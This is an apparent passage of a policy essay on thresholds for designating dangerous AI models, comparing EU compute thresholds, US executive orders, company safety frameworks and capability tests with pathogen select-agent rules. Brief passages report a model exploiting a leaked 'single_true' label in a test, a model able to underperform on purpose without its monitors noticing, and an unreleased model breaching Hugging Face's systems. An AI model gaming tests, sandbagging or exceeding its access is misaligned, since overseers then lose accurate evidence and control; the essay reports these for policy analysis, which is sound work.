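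In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities", which is the legal standard. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission interprets this as a level that rises over time. The compute threshold does not rise with it. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced in 2023. A similar model today is not, but it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer can persuade the Commission otherwise.

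The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, which appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy of training
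- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, presumed high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

Three of these criteria measure what went into the model, and two measure how many people use it. Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations directly concerns what the model can do, and none mentions weapons or hacking. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure reach because some harms, such as those from bias, matter most when many people use a model. Reach is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, since one user may be enough to cause harm.

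The EU's lower figure shows how much judgement can go into setting a threshold. The Commission's draft put it at 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), and the final version raised it to 10^23. The Commission said that several of the small models it had first used as examples were non-commercial research projects, which it considered unrepresentative. It wanted a figure typical of models with about a billion parameters. But of the eight models in its final annex, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23 and one with 600 million falls above it.

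In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

The states kept the higher figure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments, including the $500 million revenue test, that brought it close to California's law.

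### More ordinary models above the line

When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website that covers AI compliance, cited Epoch's data for a total of 12 in April 2026 and more than 30 in early May, without explaining the change. Epoch had already counted more than 30 the year before, so the count of 12 probably used a narrower definition, and 30 is best treated as a minimum.

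Many more models exceed the EU's lower figure of 10^23. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be. All these counts are partly guesswork, because leading developers often don't publish their training compute.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A Tech Jacks Solutions page attributes a lower projection to Epoch. It puts the number above 10^25 at 80 by 2028, which would still be more than double the 2025 count. The same page gives a doubling time of about 5.2 months for compute. If the largest training runs keep growing at that rate, a frontier developer would go from the EU's threshold to California's,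 a tenfold increase, in about 17 months.

A threshold that covers too many models mainly creates extra work. Developers of unremarkable models have to do the same paperwork as leading developers, and the regulator has to spread its staff across all of them.

### More dangerous models below it

The select agent rules also have numerical thresholds, for toxins. A milligram of botulinum neurotoxin will be just as poisonous in ten years, but the capability developers can get from 10^25 training operations keeps rising as they find ways to get more out of each one.

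Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed to produce it then falls threefold a year. After one year a developer needs about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, after two years 1.1 × 10^24, and after three years 3.7 × 10^23. The last figure is the compute used to train a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex.

Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, concede that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and cite work from 2024 by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's group found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The ends of that range lead to very different results:

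| Rate of decline | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^25 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (1.8-fold a year) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| Halving every 5 months (5.3-fold a year) | 6.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 years |

At the fastest rate, a model could have the ability while being too small to meet the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, let alone the one for systemic risk. Ho's data ended in 2023, but a 2025 follow-up by Ho and others, based on scores across many benchmarks, found a higher rate than the first study, which makes the bottom row more plausible. But neither study measured dangerous abilities. The first measured how well models predict ordinary text, and the compute needed to help with a weapon could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed to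 predict text.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many benchmarks, but its training compute was well below the EU threshold. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

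Distillation widens the gap because of how the EU counts compute. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a parent model and 2 × 10^24 to train a smaller one to imitate it, including those needed to generate the parent's answers. Only the 2 × 10^24 counts towards the smaller model's total. If the same company made both, the Commission might still treat the smaller model as a later stage of its parent, but the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends.

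Specialised data can also make a model capable in its field with relatively little compute. In February 2025, a month after the American order lapsed, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, an open-weight model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the order's threshold for biological models. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Evo 2 probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model anyway. The guidelines' criteria include generating language, images or video, and their examples of models outside their scope include a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

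Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online, 2026), an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes a growing emphasis on such refinements. EU and Californian law both count fine-tuning towards the training total, so in principle their thresholds can take these refinements into account. Neither law counts the computation used when the model runs. If a developer lets a model write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer instead of 100, the computation per answer rises about a hundredfold, but the training total stays the same.

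The Commission's power to designate smaller models covers only part of this gap, because the Commission has to find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which keep improving. A cheap model released in 2028 might do everything that worried officials about the leading models of 2026 and still be well behind the leading models of 2028. It would not qualify on capability alone, although it could do as much harm as the older models unless defences had improved. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the same restriction for a different reason. They argue that large-scale manipulation and discrimination can come from many kinds of model, and that a compute threshold may miss small systems built into critical infrastructure while including large ones that few people rely on.

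### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler called compute the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve "regulatory oversight and further scrutiny", but they did not propose using it to settle whether a model is dangerous. On this view, the threshold determines only which models must be tested, and the test results determine what safeguards follow. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time on unnecessary tests.

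Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. A compute threshold will flag a very large model whether or not anyone has anticipated its dangers. They would use compute limits to stop large training runs altogether, but their point also applies to using compute only as a filter.

California's law is fairly close to this design. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a framework, and the framework's own capability thresholds determine the safeguards. The EU's law is further from it. A model above 10^25 operations is subject to all the duties for systemic risk, including cybersecurity, and a developer that contests the classification must comply while the Commission decides. Compute doesn't decide everything, because developers must also evaluate the model and the results affect how much mitigation it needs, but the developer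 of a harmless model above the line must still do more than test it.

Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are a more serious problem for the defence. If compute decides which models must be tested, no one has to test these. The Commission could still designate one, but it would need evidence of what the model can do, and the systemic-risk rules would not have required the developer to produce any.

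Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover many more models. To keep up with three years of decline at threefold a year, the EU would have to lower it from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23. In mid-2025, Epoch counted about 30 models above 10^25 and at least 201 above 10^23, which is slightly below the lowered threshold. A regulator that can get to know 30 models well would have trouble doing the same for a couple of hundred, many of them from small companies and research groups that the threshold was supposed to spare.

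The filter works best when the first model to gain a new ability is also one of the largest. A regulator that tests it learns what smaller models will probably be able to do later, and the last column of the table above gives a rough idea of how much later. If the frontier model used 10^26 FLOP, models trained with 10^25 would gain the same ability between 1.4 and 3.9 years later. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA. DeepSeek's V3 fits this pattern, since it roughly matched larger models that already existed.

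Specialised biological models can have abilities that no larger general model had first. A separate, lower threshold for them, like the 10^23 in the rescinded American order, would at least bring them to a regulator's attention, although that figure was as prone to drift as any other. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the AI Act's one-dimensional compute thresholds already depart from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on which technology a company uses. Setting a different figure for each kind of training data would depart from it further.

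*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using training compute as the threshold "for now" because developers already have to track it for other purposes, such as calculating energy use. It also calls for capability as an alternative test, but concedes that benchmarks go out of date too quickly and vary too much for the law to rely on them fully.

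## Using capability tests as the threshold

A company or regulator can set a threshold based on what a model can do instead of on its training compute. To do this, it has to describe a route to harm, identify the ability that would make that route feasible, choose tests that measure the ability, set a cutoff score, and decide how much uncertainty in the result to accept.

### The conotoxin limit

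Officials followed these steps when HHS doubled the exempt amount of short paralytic conotoxins from 100 to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had written attack scenarios and modelled how releasing toxins at different concentrations would affect public health. HHS then compared the lethal doses of conotoxins with those of other listed toxins.

The lethal dose shows roughly how much toxin an attacker would need, so it ties the limit to the harm. Anyone who thinks the limit is wrong can argue that the scenarios are unrealistic or that the dose is mistaken. Nobody made either argument, and all eight public comments supported the change. Only four registered entities worked with the toxins.

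Even with the modelling, HHS had to use judgement to set the limit. If conotoxins are about as lethal as toxins with much higher limits, the same reasoning could have supported a limit well above 200 milligrams. HHS did not explain why it chose 200, but it may have wanted a margin for error.

### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three kinds of capability qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, but a serious danger can then go untracked because nobody has found a way to test for it.

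Each of OpenAI's fields has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High thresholds, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical threshold for hacking. That threshold refers to "zero-day" exploits, which attack through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons and another for automated research. Google DeepMind's biological threshold appears below as METR recorded it in December 2025.

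| Field | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Biology | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
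| Biology | Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Hacking | OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks |
| Hacking | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-day flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction |
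| AI research | OpenAI, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly double the pace of AI progress |

Thresholds in the same field can differ widely. OpenAI's High threshold for AI research requires a model to be as useful as giving each researcher a good assistant, while Anthropic's requires a model that could replace the whole research staff. Anthropic's alternative test, doubling the pace of progress, is also more demanding than it sounds. If developers normally improve their models ninefold in a year, by using three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

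Several of the thresholds use a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, which gets harder to measure against as years pass. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that data on attacks made without AI will become scarce as people use AI for everything. Testers may then have to recruit volunteers who work without it.

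Google DeepMind also added lower, "tracked" levels in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger an assessment and some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

Most of these thresholds are described in words, so someone still has to decide which test results meet them. METR noted that two smaller developers, Magic and xAI, rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. Anthropic concedes in its July policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. Such an argument can take account of evidence nobody foresaw, but two developers might judge it by very different standards.

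### From a description to a score

OpenAI publishes more of its calculations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests it ran on the model it released in September. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. It uses four tests of that skill and sets most of the cut-offs at the 80th percentile of expert scores.

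| Test | Experts behind the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
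| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. The result depends a good deal on choices that have little to do with the model. Astra's raw scores on the two protocol tests were only seven points apart, but it failed the one on published protocols because the experts had done much better on that test. The top fifth of 12 experts is only two or three people, so a different group could have moved the cut-off noticeably.

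The multiple-choice result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI added 16 that the model had refused or only partly answered for safety reasons. Astra would have reached the cut-off of 48 if it had answered ten of those 16 correctly. Counting all 16 as correct is cautious, and OpenAI presents the adjusted figure of 54 as an upper bound.

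The Critical threshold in biology concerns a different ability, the design of new pathogens. OpenAI's four tests for it use harmless stand-ins, such as predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. OpenAI set the cut-offs for three of the tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says each was difficult to set. Astra did not reach the cut-off on any of the four tests.

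### What the modelling leaves out

The conotoxin limit is based on the effect that a given amount of toxin would have on public health. OpenAI has a threat model for each field, but it does not state in its system card how much more likely an attack becomes when a model scores 31% on the virology test instead of 20%. A model that reaches the cut-off does as well on the test as a good virologist, but a novice who can consult a virologist may still fail for lack of equipment, money or patience.

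Jackson and colleagues make this criticism of company thresholds in general, calling them largely qualitative or based on capability. They argue that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but do not define how much help is too much. They say a benchmark mainly shows whether a model has an ability, while the risk also depends on who wants to use it, what else those people need and how well defended their targets are.

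Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises the chance on one step to 90% raises the total to 5.6%. A model that raises the chance on every step to 70% raises the total to 17%, although it helps less with the step that the first model improves. A company that tests only the supposed bottleneck could therefore underestimate a model that gives moderate help with every step.

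Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. Jackson and colleagues describe work on cyberattacks that estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Experts translate scores on two hacking benchmarks into these quantities, and a simulation combines them into a range of expected annual losses. This is the nearest AI equivalent of the conotoxin modelling, but its inputs are much less reliable, and some of the expert estimates come from language models imitating experts. Most risk models of this kind also assume that the chances of success at each step are independent, which is rarely justified because an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others.

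### Designating a model in doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stricter safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

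Such a precaution can last a long time. OpenAI was still classifying its models as High in biology "precautionarily" fourteen months later, when it released Astra. The company says that further trials of people's laboratory work with and without a model's help could still change the conclusion.

OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra's hacking much faster. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently publicised flaws in V8, the software that runs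 JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

HHS settled a doubtful case the other way in 2024, when it decided not to add four hantaviruses to the select agent list. It found it unclear whether they posed a severe threat, since they seldom pass directly between people and are hard to grow in a laboratory. It also cited the cost of registering and inspecting laboratories for no current need. One reason to be more cautious with AI is that a new model may reach millions of users within days, whereas a hantavirus will probably have changed little by the next review.

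How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous model undesignated, and *C* the cost of designating a harmless one. Designation is worth it on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as burdening a harmless one, a regulator should designate any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being dangerous. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should designate only models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a reasonable standard only when missing a dangerous model is much worse than burdening a harmless one.

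Companies write little in their frameworks about where they stand between these positions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have published, so a firm with good unpublished procedures could score badly. But outsiders cannot check a company's decisions against a risk tolerance it has not stated.

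A precautionary rule also covers a larger share of models as they improve, because developers can rule out fewer dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

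Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions paired capability levels with required safeguards, and that the first committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but under the new version, crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than the policy recommends for the whole industry.

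OpenAI is also revising its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for going beyond the current approach, with monitoring and evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) links the revision to models nearing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The announcement followed a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

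### Why scores mislead

A test stops being useful once nearly every new model passes it. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to two of its four High biological tests, the multiple-choice questions and the unpublished protocols, and is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would have passed one of the remaining two, which would support the designation much less strongly. A published test stops being useful sooner because its questions end up in training data. The American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, which should help keep its questions out of training data.

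Tests can also give away hints about their answers. One test, which OpenAI has now retired, asked a model to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Each set of five contained exactly one such protein. The model was not supposed to know this, but some versions of Astra worked it out from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error by understating what a model can do, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Omitting the second can matter a great deal, because an attacker who can tell whether an exploit worked can keep trying. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time.

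Safety training also makes it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities, because the model may refuse tasks it could do. For its Critical biological tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. This version did slightly better on the coronavirus test and slightly worse on a protein test, so removing refusals doesn't guarantee the best score.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI monitors "metagaming", its term for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In trials where researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. The monitors could therefore have missed it if Astra had held back on the biological tests, although nobody had asked it to do so there and the trials do not show that it did.

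Capability tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A working attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence of ability, because a model can't fake one. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that the model concealed it. Much of the case for precautionary designation depends on this difference between high and low scores.

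Even an honest high score may be weak evidence of how much a model would help an attacker in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. An attacker needs to do both to use a zero-day flaw. A test such as ExploitBench, which supplies the flaws, measures only exploitation, so OpenAI needed its expert trials to show that Astra met the full Critical definition.

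The seven-month lead supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one, because ordinary models would have the same ability to exploit software flaws by about November 2026 if the trend continued. The lead gave defenders time to repair software, but it does not measure how dangerous the ability is in absolute terms.

Developers can also lower a score deliberately. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering undid about a sixth of the improvement. With a cut-off of 85%, the filtering would have taken Kimi K3.1 Pro off a list even though it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

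If the filtering made the model less useful to attackers, a threshold ought to reward that kind of effort. But Moonshot published the weights in November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026), so anyone with suitable data can try to train the missing knowledge back in. For an open-weight model, a regulator would learn more from a test that includes some of this retraining than from a test of the model as released.

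### False alarms and missed models

A fairly accurate test can still produce a list with many mistakes if most of the models tested are harmless. Suppose a regulator tests 40 models, of which 4 are dangerous, and the test detects 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 3.6 of the 36 harmless ones, so half of the designations are mistaken.

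A second test helps, but its effect depends on how the regulator combines the results. The figures below assume that both tests are equally accurate and, except in the last row, that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models designated | Harmless models designated | Dangerous models missed | Share of designations mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
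| Designate if both tests flag the model | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Designate if either test flags it | 3.96 | 6.84 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Both tests must flag it, but half the false alarms have a shared cause | 3.24 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 38% |

Compared with using one test, requiring both removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models missed. Accepting either test misses almost no dangerous models, but nearly two-thirds of the designations are wrong. If missing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as designating a harmless one, accepting either test does the least harm of the three basic rules, at 7.6 units against 11.6 for one test and 15.6 for requiring both. If a miss does only five times as much harm, requiring both does the least.

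The last row is probably closer to practice. Two biological tests that both count refusals as correct answers will tend to flag the same over-cautious model, and two that use the same weak prompting will tend to miss the same capable one. A second test helps most when it works differently from the first. OpenAI, for example, followed its benchmarks with expert trials. A regulator could also impose temporary duties when one test flags a model, then confirm or lift them after another test, which would limit how long the duties apply to a harmless model.

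The share of designations that are mistaken depends as much on the mix of models tested as on the test itself. If 20 of the 40 models were dangerous, the original test would make 18 correct designations and 2 mistaken ones, so 10% of designations would be mistaken. Filtering out models before testing also lowers this share if most of those removed are harmless, which is a reason to use compute to decide which models to test.

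All of this assumes that someone knows the 90% and 10% figures. Researchers estimate such figures for a medical test by checking its results against diagnoses that doctors establish later. For AI, there are few confirmed cases of serious misuse to check against, particularly in biology, and a model that nobody has misused may still be dangerous. The nearest substitute is a trial that measures how much people achieve with a model's help, but such trials are slow, and researchers cannot ethically let participants finish tasks involving the worst weapons.

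## Making the designation: who decides, on what evidence and how openly

Once a threshold exists, someone has to decide which pathogens or models meet it. American health officials publish their proposed changes to the pathogen list and respond to public comments. When the European Commission designates an AI model, it deals mainly with the developer. American security officials designate AI models using criteria they have kept secret.

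| | Select agents | EU models with systemic risk | US covered frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | HHS | The developer, the Commission or a scientific panel | The developer, voluntarily |
| Who decides | HHS | The Commission | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Main evidence | Scientific studies, expert advice, public comments | Training compute, or the criteria in Annex XIII | A classified test of hacking ability |
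| Published criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can comment | Anyone | The developer | Developers that officials choose to consult |
| Published result | The list, with reasons | A list of models | None required |

### Nipah virus and the use of public comment

CDC began its latest revision of the select agent list in March 2020 with an advance notice, asking the public for suggestions before it proposed any changes. A technical advisory committee of federal experts considered the replies in seven meetings between June and December 2020, and invited other government specialists to answer its questions. HHS published its proposals in January 2024 and received 44 distinct comments by the 1 April deadline. The final rule followed in December, with replies to the comments, and took effect in January 2025.

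One proposal was to move Nipah, a bat-borne virus that can cause fatal brain inflammation in people, into Tier 1. Nine of the ten commenters opposed it. Eight wrote that HHS had not justified treating Nipah more strictly than other listed agents in Risk Group 4, the group for the most dangerous pathogens. The ninth could not see what the designation would add.

HHS overruled them. It cited the Tier 1 standard in Executive Order 13546 and pointed to the virus's spread between people, high death rate, lasting neurological damage and low infectious dose. The dose is low only for some routes of infection, since the range HHS gave runs from 10 to 10 million infectious units depending on the route.

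These are good reasons to think Nipah dangerous, but the eight commenters had asked for a comparison, and HHS did not explain why other Risk Group 4 agents should stay in the lower tier. Elsewhere in the rule, it made the more practical argument that every laboratory registered for Nipah was also registered for another Tier 1 agent, so it already had the extra security. When a designation adds so little burden, officials need less evidence of danger to justify it.

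HHS proposed removing the bacteria that make botulinum toxin from Tier 1. Nine of 14 commenters agreed, three objected and two asked for clarification. But HHS dropped the change after the objectors warned that laboratories would have to keep two sets of rules separate, sometimes within a single experiment.

HHS clearly does not decide by the number of comments on each side. The botulinum objectors gave officials practical information about laboratory work, whereas the Nipah objectors disputed a judgement about danger that HHS regards as its own to make. Public comment seems better at exposing unworkable rules than at changing an agency's mind about risk. Still, because HHS had to publish its response, anyone can see where it is incomplete on Nipah and raise the point again at the next review.

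The procedure is slow. The Nipah change took nearly eleven months from proposal to final rule. But an agency can move faster by acting first and still have to explain its decision to the public later. In November 2021, HHS listed laboratory-made viruses that combine the Covid virus with virulence factors from the original SARS virus, and it published the final rule explaining the decision 16 months later.

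### Notification and designation in the EU

The EU's procedure usually starts with the developer, which must notify the Commission of any model that passes the compute threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the notification must include information showing that the model does so. The developer can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If the Commission learns of a model that the developer should have reported but did not, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

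The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission still makes the decision, but experts outside the Commission and the developer have a formal way to start the process, which they lack under Executive Order 14409.

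The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list and does not require the Commission to publish the notifications. It is unclear how many notifications the Commission had received by December 2026, whether it had designated any model on its own initiative, or how complete any published list is. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the threshold, which gives a rough idea of how long a complete list would be.

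Even without a list, a developer in Europe can work out its position fairly well, because the threshold and the method of counting compute are public. The Commission has more discretion over models below the threshold, but it must follow published criteria.

### Executive Order 14409

The American procedure comes from section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up the following:

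1. A classified benchmarking process that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model under development meets that threshold.
3. Government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners".
4. Joint selection of those partners by the developer and the government.

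The director of the NSA makes the "determination", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others. Grammatically, "determination" refers to setting the threshold, but commentators, including De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, have generally taken it to cover decisions about individual models too.

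The NSA is a natural choice because few other agencies know as much about hacking. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, said that AI governance should sit "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

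The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had access for two weeks before the public, the public launch would come about six weeks after the government first received the model.

The designation also gives some defenders access they might not otherwise have. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

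Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the order invokes none. The president therefore gave up very little power by including the statement. Officials could still try to control releases through other laws, or through requests that a company would be unwise to refuse.

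### From the June shutdown to the December deadlines

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

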